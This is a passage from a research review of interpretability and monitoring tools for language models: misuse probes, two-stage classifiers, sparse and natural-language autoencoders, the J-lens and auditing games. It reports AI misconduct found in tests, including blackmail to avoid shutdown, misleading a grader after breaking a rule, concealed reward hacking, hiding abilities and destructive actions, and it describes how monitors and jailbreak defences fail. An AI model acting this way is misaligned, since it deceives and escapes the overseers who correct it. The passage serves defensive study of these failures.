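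Combining the probe with Flash worked better than using either alone. The combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Flash. With Flash handling about 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The team found this setting by comparing many thresholds on the test data, so the gain in accuracy may be slightly overstated.

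The team says these findings informed misuse probes that now run in public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, not the live system.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, of which the probe catches 90. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is:

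$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.083$$

Only about 8% of the requests the probe flags are harmful, so if the company refused them all, it would refuse about eleven harmless requests for each harmful one.

Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of short harmless prompts, and Flash flagged 0.3%. At the same base rate, about 1.3% of the probe's flags would be right, compared with about 3% of Flash's. The test prompts were all about coding, which resembles cyberattacks more than most conversations do, so the figures for general traffic could be better.

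A second stage helps because it only has to examine the flagged requests. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier confirms 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. Of the 1,090 flags, it keeps about 86 correct ones and 20 false ones, raising the share of correct flags from 8% to 81%. The system misses a few more attacks, catching about 86 of the 100 instead of 90.

The example assumes that the probe and the second classifier make errors independently. But the harmless requests that a probe flags are probably the ones that look most like attacks, so the second classifier is more likely to misclassify them too. Two-stage monitoring therefore works best when the stages make different mistakes.

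### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic turned to probes to make an existing defence cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which separate language models screened users' requests and Claude's answers. This screening added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations from ordinary users.

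Cunningham and colleagues (2025) tested whether the protected model's own activations could be used for part of this work. They trained probes on a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family to detect requests related to biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The running-average probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that takes 2% of the main model's compute, though the probe itself takes almost no compute to run. Retraining only the model's last layer worked better, roughly matching a classifier that takes 25%.

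In a two-stage system, the average cost per request is the first stage's cost plus the second stage's cost multiplied by the share of requests passed on to it. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, and a second stage as expensive as the main model handles 5% of requests, the total is 5.1% of the main model's cost. Systems like this cost less than a tenth as much as the strongest classifier, with no significant loss of accuracy. The costs were illustrative, because the real ones depend on confidential details of the models. The team also hadn't let anyone attack the probes directly.

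Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The probe reads activations from every layer at every token while Claude writes its answer. (Wu and Wei's CC++ probe follows this design.) On a set of recorded jailbreaks, the probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations, while the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one becomes dangerous later. The opening appears once with each label, so ordinary training would push its score towards 0.5. Anthropic's method first averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens, to give $\bar{z}_t$. It then weights the training error at each position by how harmful the probe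 thinks the text is:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_s/\tau}}$$

The team set the constant $\tau$ to 1, so a position where $\bar{z}_t$ is 4 counts about 400 times as much as one where it is −2. The harmless opening hardly affects training, so it can keep its low score. Training heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless conversation, which makes sense because a single alarm would stop the answer.

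When the probe's score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with this classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other, which makes the second score more useful. Used alone, the probe caught nearly as many attacks as the Haiku classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

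The table compares this system with its three predecessors. "Serious failures" are attacks in which people Anthropic recruited to break the defences got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute, first version = 100 | Real traffic refused | Serious failures | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
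| Two language-model stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The compute saving comes from replacing the first language-model stage with a probe and sending less traffic to the second. In the version with two language-model stages, the first used about 77% of the compute and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on only 5.5%. Multiplying 27.8 by 0.23, the second stage's share of the compute, and by 0.55, the ratio of the traffic passed on, gives the reported figure of 3.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the new system's compute at about 1% of that used to run Claude Opus 4.

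The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic claims an 87% drop in its summary, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when the company reran the first version for this comparison, that version refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The version with two language-model stages refused less than the one with a probe.

The probe system's refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system ran on real traffic but its decisions didn't affect users. The rate includes all refused queries, some of which may have been harmful. Out of a million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 on to the next stage, and the system would refuse about 500. If 100 of the million were harmful, as in the example above, at least 400 or so of those refusals would still be mistakes.

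The evidence on robustness is weaker than the falling failure rates suggest. At the failure rate of the version with two language-model stages, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious failures on average, so finding one is no sign of improvement over that version. The first version would have produced 3.7, so that comparison is more encouraging, but the difference could still be luck. Nobody in the programme found a single strategy that worked on all eight questions, but the same was true of the previous version until outside experts found one with considerable effort.

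Anthropic also claims in its summary that probes are harder to fool than monitors that read text, because attackers can't easily control a model's internal representations. But according to the 2025 study, probes could turn out to be less robust under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked.

Almost all these results come from the companies themselves. The machine-learning conference ICLR published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but reviewers can't rerun experiments on Claude. The paper thanks the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, so it had some outside scrutiny, but the published figures are Anthropic's. Not all two-stage systems start with a probe. According to the same paper, the first stage of OpenAI's biology monitor is a classifier that detects whether the topic is biology.

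False alarms were still a problem in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, and that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, calls the same choice temporary while the company works on the false-positive rate.

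### Harmless conversations full of alarming words

Experts trigger many false alarms because a biologist's ordinary questions contain the same terms as a dangerous request. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to Anthropic's training method, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, but they ran their experiments on open models, mostly with 8 or 9 billion parameters and none with more than 32 billion.

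The probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so that one suspicious passage is less likely to determine the result. Training also penalises uneven scores within a harmless conversation. On the biological data, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this method caught about 36% more harmful conversations than strong existing probes. The AUROC was already 0.974, and the new method removed 31% of the remaining error, raising it to about 0.982. A small gain in AUROC can therefore matter a great deal for a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare.

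The explanation for the gain is less certain. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so a single extreme token can raise the scores of eight windows, which means the method doesn't strictly require evidence from different places. The gain was also modest when He and colleagues changed only the training objective on chemical-weapons data. A version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates rose by 1.7 to 2.8 points, while results for the same method had a standard deviation of up to 2.6 points between training runs.

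He and colleagues also got better results from the separate outputs of the attention and MLP steps than from the residual stream, which most probes read. On the chemical data, MLP outputs beat the residual stream by 7 to 12 points on the same measure in all three model families. This second finding could matter more for probing in general, because if it also holds on frontier models, existing monitors could improve without new labels. The new probe still did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where false alarms do most harm to legitimate users.

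### Test awareness in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic also looks inside its models for properties of the model rather than the user. It publishes the results in system cards, documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, concludes that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't mention this in its output (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that neither probes nor written output showed signs of test awareness in 83.0% of turns in simulated conversations. Only the activations suggested it in 6.5% of turns, the model mentioned it in 1.1%, and the remaining 9.4% were unclear.

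On these figures, someone who read only the model's output would miss about six in every seven turns with signs of awareness. But the unclear group is larger than all the positive groups combined, so the true proportion could be quite different. Nobody has an independent record of how the model internally classified each conversation, so the company can't calculate how often the probe is wrong.

Section 4b of the same summary describes a monitoring system that ran during the model's training. It used sparse autoencoder features for deception, test awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) to pick out transcripts to read. This is less demanding than judging the model, because a false alarm only wastes some of the reader's time.

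Anthropic has also tried suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's internal representations of being tested. According to the website All Things How, this increased the model's deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, even though fewer than 1% of the main test transcripts for Opus 4.7 mention being tested. This suggests that the representations affect what the model does, although suppressing them could also disturb something else. Repeating the intervention with unrelated directions of equal strength would help to tell these explanations apart.

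Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company's interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. But "aware" may be too strong, since a feature that responds to wrongdoing in general could also be active simply because the model is processing a description of a destructive act.

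Outsiders have questioned how far such findings can be trusted. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that the card underestimates test awareness. It also notes that most of the models judging the results come from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Test awareness is hard to measure consistently even when a model puts it into words. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the same card, notes that one measure showed an increase over recent models and another showed a decrease.

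### Why misuse is an easier target than hidden intentions

The misuse results are good evidence that a probing recipe can work on a frontier model, but misuse is easier to label than a hidden goal. Anthropic writes down which requests are allowed and has a language model generate examples of allowed and disallowed requests, tens of thousands of each. The harm is also visible in the conversation, so an expert or another model can check a doubtful label. Developers have no confirmed natural example of a model with a hidden goal, and no rule that would let them write one.

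The same difference makes probes for hidden intentions harder to test than misuse probes. A company can estimate how many attacks a misuse probe misses by paying people to attack the model and checking whether the answers they get are dangerous. It can estimate false alarms from ordinary traffic, because nearly all of that traffic is harmless. Neither method works for hidden intentions. Nobody can commission a real case of a model deceiving its developer, and using ordinary traffic as the harmless sample would assume that the model is honest there, which is in doubt.

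The second stage would also be much less useful. In the example with a million requests, the slower classifier could sort the 1,090 flags because it could read what each user had asked for. But a competent lie may look just like an honest answer, so a classifier that reads the text would have little evidence to tell them apart. The developer would have no reliable way to find the 90 correct flags among the 1,090.

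Evaluation awareness is somewhere between the two. Researchers have labels for which conversations are tests, but not for which ones the model treats as tests. An experiment like the one on Opus 4.7 partly avoids this problem, because researchers can observe whether suppressing a representation makes the model behave worse, even if they don't know which conversations it treats as tests.

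## Tools that read more than one property, and how they fare on large models

A developer can train a probe only for a property that someone has thought of and can label, but many problems with new models appear before anyone has thought of a property to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that came up while Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Nobody knew why, so there was no hypothesis to turn into labels for a probe. To handle such surprises, a research programme needs tools that suggest hypotheses. Several such tools now run on commercial models, but their output is harder to check than a probe's.

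### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Its encoder works out how strongly each dictionary item is present in an activation, and its decoder adds the items back together:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of item $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero.

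A dictionary with the items (1, 1) and (1, 0) reproduces the activations of all four statements about Paris and Cairo. The true statements, (1, 1) and (3, 3), use only the first item, while the false ones, (2, 0) and (4, 2), both use the second at a strength of 2. The second item therefore detects falsehood, although training used no labels. To discover that it stands for falsehood, a researcher or a language model still has to look at the texts that activate it and work out what they have in common.

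Real dictionaries can have millions of items and still miss concepts the model knows. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 34 million items on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but the team found items for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts need larger dictionaries and more training text, so a model that knows more will probably need a larger dictionary to cover the same share of its concepts. Autoencoders take little compute to run once trained, and Anthropic has used them on models as capable as Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

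When the question is known in advance, a plain probe usually works as well as a probe on sparse autoencoder features, or better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 datasets, including cases with few labels, wrong labels or shifted test data, where meaningful features might be expected to help. Probes on sparse autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on detecting harmful requests in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). A linear probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts, while probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features generalised worse. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

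Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that such comparisons test the wrong use of autoencoders. This is a reasonable defence, since anyone with labels for a concept already knows what to look for. But it means autoencoders should be judged by whether they find concepts nobody has labelled.

### Tracing one answer

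A list of active dictionary items doesn't show which of them led to the model's answer. An attribution graph tries to show this for one prompt and one output token. The researcher finds the active items at each layer and token, then uses gradients to estimate how much each one raises the items after it and, eventually, the output. To a first approximation, an item's effect on an output score $y$ is its strength multiplied by the sensitivity of $y$ to it:

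$$\text{effect}_i \approx f_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

For example, an item with strength 3 and sensitivity 0.8 contributes 2.4. Discarding the weak links leaves a diagram small enough to read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph on Opus 4.6 to explain a misreported calculation. A user asked the model to work out a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the team had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, an item for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it influenced the answer more than the item for the tool's 92 did. The model had apparently worked out the sum in advance and relied on its own result.

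Each attribution graph explains only one output, and it can't include anything missing from the dictionary. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced many behaviours of Claude Haiku 3.5 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These graphs are therefore better suited to testing an explanation than to searching a large number of conversations for problems.

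### Words a model is ready to produce

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is much cheaper and doesn't need a dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. They measure how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ changes the final layer at the same token and at later ones, $t'$. Then they average over tokens and 1,000 prompts:

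$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix and then applying the model's usual last step scores every token in the vocabulary, and the researcher reads the highest-scoring tokens. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The top tokens changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones, though none of these appeared in the output.

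The team also tested whether the model uses these representations. They split the activation pattern for a concept, such as a sport, into a part made up of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variation. Yet when the team swapped one concept for another, changing that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while changing the remainder did so in 5%. One theory of consciousness describes a "global workspace", a store of information that many parts of the brain can use. Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set of representations to that workspace, though the lens can be useful whether or not the comparison holds.

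Their most relevant safety result comes from a fictional scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while the model read the prompt. After the team removed the directions for about 30 such words, the model mentioned being tested in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. This is good evidence that recognising the test was one reason for the model's good behaviour, though the model still declined to blackmail in 93% of runs.

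The main results come from Sonnet 4.5, with checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and some analyses on Opus 4.6. The lens can only identify concepts that are a single token, and it outputs a list of words without showing how they relate. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues found that models can do well-practised tasks without using the representations the lens reads, and they warn that a misaligned behaviour might become automatic in the same way.

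### Describing activations in sentences

A natural-language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to reduce the squared error:

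$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\,\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor and $z$ is the description. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, writing several descriptions of the same activation and receiving a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. This training alone doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text. The team therefore first trains the verbalizer on summaries by another Claude model, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. The finished autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

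These descriptions helped explain the foreign-language replies. When one user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., Opus 4.6 replied in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples. The result is strong because the tool suggested an unexpected cause and the training data confirmed it. In another case, Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then set a variable indicating that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's output never mentioned.

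However, the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were right more often than isolated ones. The team could check only claims about the text, so the error rate for claims about what the model was thinking is unknown, as it is for probes for test awareness.

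Evaluation awareness shows both the method's value and this difficulty. The team took 50 random tokens from each Opus 4.6 transcript and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test. The rate fell or stayed the same when the team made prompts more realistic. But on the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model believes it is being tested.

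This tool also needs much more compute than others. On Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or about 580 processor-hours. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating five million. The team considers it impractical to describe every token of conversations longer than about that. Each generated token takes more compute for larger models, because the verbalizer is as large as the model it describes.

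The J-lens can do part of this work with far fewer resources. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator six Opus 4.6 transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had been thinking. On four transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the lens as with the natural-language autoencoder. It did worse with the lens on the Russian reply, because no word related to Russian appeared in the lens before "vodka". The correct answers came from the earlier autoencoder study, so the comparison favours the autoencoder.

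### Who finds the planted flaw

An auditing game is a more demanding test, because the investigators don't know what they are looking for and someone else knows the answer. The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model then learned to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models score recipes with chocolate higher. To win, investigators had to find the model's underlying aim as well as its odd habits.

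Researchers have since reused this model, or close copies of it, to compare tools. The two rows on sparse autoencoders are based on Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' summary of work by Bricken and colleagues.

| Investigator | Tools and data | Found the hidden aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Model weights and training data | Yes |
| One human team | Chat access only | No |
| AI agent | Sparse autoencoder trained on data that included the fictional study | Sometimes |
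| AI agent | Sparse autoencoder trained on data without the study | No |
| AI agent | Natural-language autoencoder trained on general data | Sometimes |

The human teams could also search the training data, so their success is weak evidence about interpretability alone. The results with AI agents are more informative. A sparse autoencoder helped only when its own training data described the flaw, so it may have worked mainly as a way of searching that data. In the newer study, sparse autoencoders found features for individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The natural-language autoencoder's output sometimes mentioned that idea, and occasionally the Oxford study. Its own training text did not mention the study, but the autoencoder began as a copy of the model, which had already been trained on text about the study.

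That success depended on a favourable choice of layer. Earlier work on the same model had located the relevant representation just before the middle of the network, and the team trained its autoencoder there. Results from an autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through the network included references to individual biases but not to reward models. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train autoencoders at several layers. The tool also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found. The agent did well when it had no interpretability tool and could only search the pretraining documents.

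The J-lens also showed traces of this model's aim. "Reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words on ordinary prompts, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and never appeared for a normal version of the model. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to count. An investigator who didn't would have seen "reward" and "bias" in a list dominated by words like "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

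A single flawed model can't show how a tool performs in general. Anthropic's *AuditBench* therefore contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as secretly promoting a country's interests. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. The best tools overall used another language model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, without looking inside it. Interpretability tools helped mainly with the easier models. In many cases a tool produced accurate evidence but the agent still didn't identify the hidden behaviour, because it ignored the evidence, lost it among irrelevant findings or drew the wrong conclusion.

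Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got better results by training models to report their own behaviour. They made 682 copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small set of additional weights, the adapter, which makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. It can also be attached to other versions of the original model whose behaviour is unknown. On the AuditBench versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an agent with the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the model's internals. The agent could make ten guesses per run and needed only one to be correct, yet it still missed the behaviour in 41% of runs. *LoRAcles*, which trains a language model to answer questions about another model's finetuning weights, also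 claims the best results on AuditBench.

With the adapter, a Llama version of the reward-exploiting model revealed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but never stated its overall aim. Natural-language autoencoders showed the opposite pattern on the original model, so the two tools might work well together.

Adapters also did somewhat better than earlier methods on a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one team trained models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models. According to Shenoy and colleagues, none of the ten methods in the original game reliably identified them. With the adapter, the two models they tested described something like hiding an ability in 33% of responses, against 16% for AuditBench models that weren't hiding any. This difference is useful, but it comes from two models, and the descriptions didn't match what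 those models had learned to do.

False reports are the adapter's main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the original model, many of the behaviours it reported came from the training examples and were not real. A related problem, which matters more for frontier models, is that the adapter works best on behaviours learned after the version it was trained on. Models reported two AuditBench behaviours in 22% to 26% of responses when the behaviours were learned later, but in only 8% to 10% when the original model already had them. A hidden goal that emerged during a frontier model's main training would also be in the original model, unless the developer had saved an earlier version without it.

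### Do these tools work better on larger models?

Some researchers suspect that the J-lens, natural-language autoencoders and introspection adapters give much better results on large models such as Claude than on open models with 27 or 70 billion parameters. If so, tests on small models could make these tools look worse than they are, and a programme should move to large models early. The published measurements only partly support this suspicion.

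The best evidence comes from the adapters. Shenoy and colleagues trained them in the same way on three Qwen3 models and tested them on new behaviours of familiar kinds. The share of correct reports rose from 37.7% on the 0.6B model to 77.3% on the 14B model. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size, so model size alone doesn't explain the rise. But on the less familiar AuditBench behaviours, the 14B model reached only about 10%, and training on more kinds of behaviour stopped helping. Llama-3.3-70B averaged between 26% and 41% on some of the AuditBench models, depending on the training data. This increase fits the suspicion, but the model family and the set of test models also changed. None of these experiments used Claude.

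The evidence on natural-language autoencoders is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them on Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which is presumably the largest of the three. The Opus autoencoder reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained known information. The researchers chose a different training budget for each model and warn against reading the results as a comparison of sizes. The autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, recovered 71% of the variation, which is within the range for the Claude models, so reconstruction doesn't suggest that open models are especially difficult.

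When researchers tell a model to think about something while copying unrelated text, the concept tends to appear in the J-lens more often if the model is larger. But larger models may be better at following that instruction, so the increase may not mean that the lens works better on them. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the representations they found change with size.

The most striking examples on Claude also came from Anthropic, whose researchers could choose the cases and search the training data for possible causes they had identified with a tool. Outsiders working on Llama or Qwen often can't search the training data. A fair test would plant the same flaw in every model of one family and give the same investigator the same tools at each size. The Qwen3 experiment comes closest, but it stops at 14 billion parameters and covers only one tool.

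### Models built to be interpretable

Another approach is to train a model so that its internal representations are readable from the start. Guide Labs, a company that develops such models, claims that they become more interpretable as they grow. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes models that must express the activation before the final prediction as a sum of three parts:

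$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, consists of concepts from a fixed list of more than 33,000 that the company uses to label the training text. The second, $\hat{u}$, consists of concepts the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the model's last step is linear, each part's contribution to a prediction can be calculated exactly.

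The company trained models over a thousandfold range of compute and fitted each of four measures with a formula that separates the number of parameters, $P$, from the number of training tokens, $D$:

$$m(P, D) = e \pm \left(A_P P^{-\alpha} + A_D D^{-\beta}\right)$$

All four measures improved with compute. More parameters mainly helped the models detect the listed concepts and keep them separate from the discovered ones. More training text mainly brought the learned concepts closer to their human descriptions. Predictions from smaller models were close to the results for the company's 8B model on three measures and too pessimistic on the fourth.

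The company ran these tests itself, and only on the representation it designed. None of the four measures is an auditing game, so they don't show whether an investigator could find a planted flaw more easily. The exact calculation applies only to the last step, so it can show that a concept raised the probability of a word, but not how the earlier layers computed that concept. A hidden goal is unlikely to be on a list of concepts written in advance. It would more probably be among the discovered concepts or in the remainder, where researchers would have to work out what it means, as they do with the items of a sparse autoencoder.

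## The models, compute, data and people a large programme would need

A programme outside the leading companies has to start with open-weight models, which are a few months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of model ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which that day's best open-weight model would have matched the frontier on this index. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

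Four months is a low estimate of open models' lag. Epoch counts an open model as level with an older one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled data. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best models.

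A lag of even six months would hardly matter by itself to a programme that runs until 2030, but open and closed models can also differ a lot inside when they score the same on the index, which measures only ability. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 148, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about eleven times as many, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Wu and Wei found on OLMo-3 that probe error depends on training as well as size, so a probe result from an open model may not hold for a closed model with the same score.

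Open models are good enough for testing recipes, maps between models and new tools. Other work needs the developer. For example, only Anthropic could search Claude's training data for the cause of the Russian replies, and only a company with customers can count false alarms on its own traffic. A developer can also compare a finished model with its earlier checkpoints, which would help it look for a goal that appeared during training.

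### Remote access

Large open models are still hard to study because few universities have the processors to run them. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of the machine-learning literature that found a growing gap in research on the internals of large models. To address this gap, Northeastern University worked with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois to develop a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF).

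A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a Python library. It might save the activation at one layer, or remove a direction and let the model continue running. NNsight converts the code into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on a model already loaded across several processors and returns the results. Many users share the loaded copy, so a job can take a fraction of a second. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded hardware is open to researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator, while anyone can run NNsight on their own machines.

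The largest model on NDIF's front page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, is Llama-3.1-405B, which has more than five times as many parameters as the largest model Wu and Wei probed. The Llama 3.1 family also includes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so repeating Wu and Wei's experiment on all three would test the size law over a fiftyfold range. This would be a cheap early project, although three sizes would give only a rough estimate of the law's slope.

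A developer could run a similar service for a closed model. Researchers would send code and receive only probe scores, without holding the weights. The developer would have to limit what the code could return, since enough raw activations might reveal valuable information about the model. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends another route, in which government agencies, AI companies and interpretability organisations sign research agreements to study weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes use.

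### Storing activations

Consider a hypothetical model with 100 layers and activations of 16,384 numbers, each stored in two bytes. Saving the residual stream after every layer for one token takes

$$100 \times 16{,}384 \times 2 = 3{,}276{,}800 \text{ bytes,}$$

or about 3.3 terabytes per million tokens. The total for a project depends mainly on how many layers and tokens it saves.

| Saved activations | Storage |
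|---|---|
| One layer, last token of a million prompts | 33 gigabytes |
| All layers, last token of a million prompts | 3.3 terabytes |
| All layers, every token of a million 100-token prompts | 328 terabytes |
| One layer, 500 million tokens of ordinary text | 16 terabytes |
| All layers, 500 million tokens of ordinary text | 1.6 petabytes |

The activations for a last-token probe from one chosen layer fit on a memory stick. Storing activations from every layer at every token takes 10,000 times as much space. A team can avoid storing activations by training its tool while the model runs, but it must then rerun the model for each new version of the tool.

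Sparse autoencoders need far more text than probes. To train a set of them on its Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the later set for Gemma 3 took about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, though the largest Gemma 3 model has only 27 billion parameters. That much storage would hold the activations from every layer of the hypothetical model for about 34 billion tokens.

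### The cost of training autoencoders

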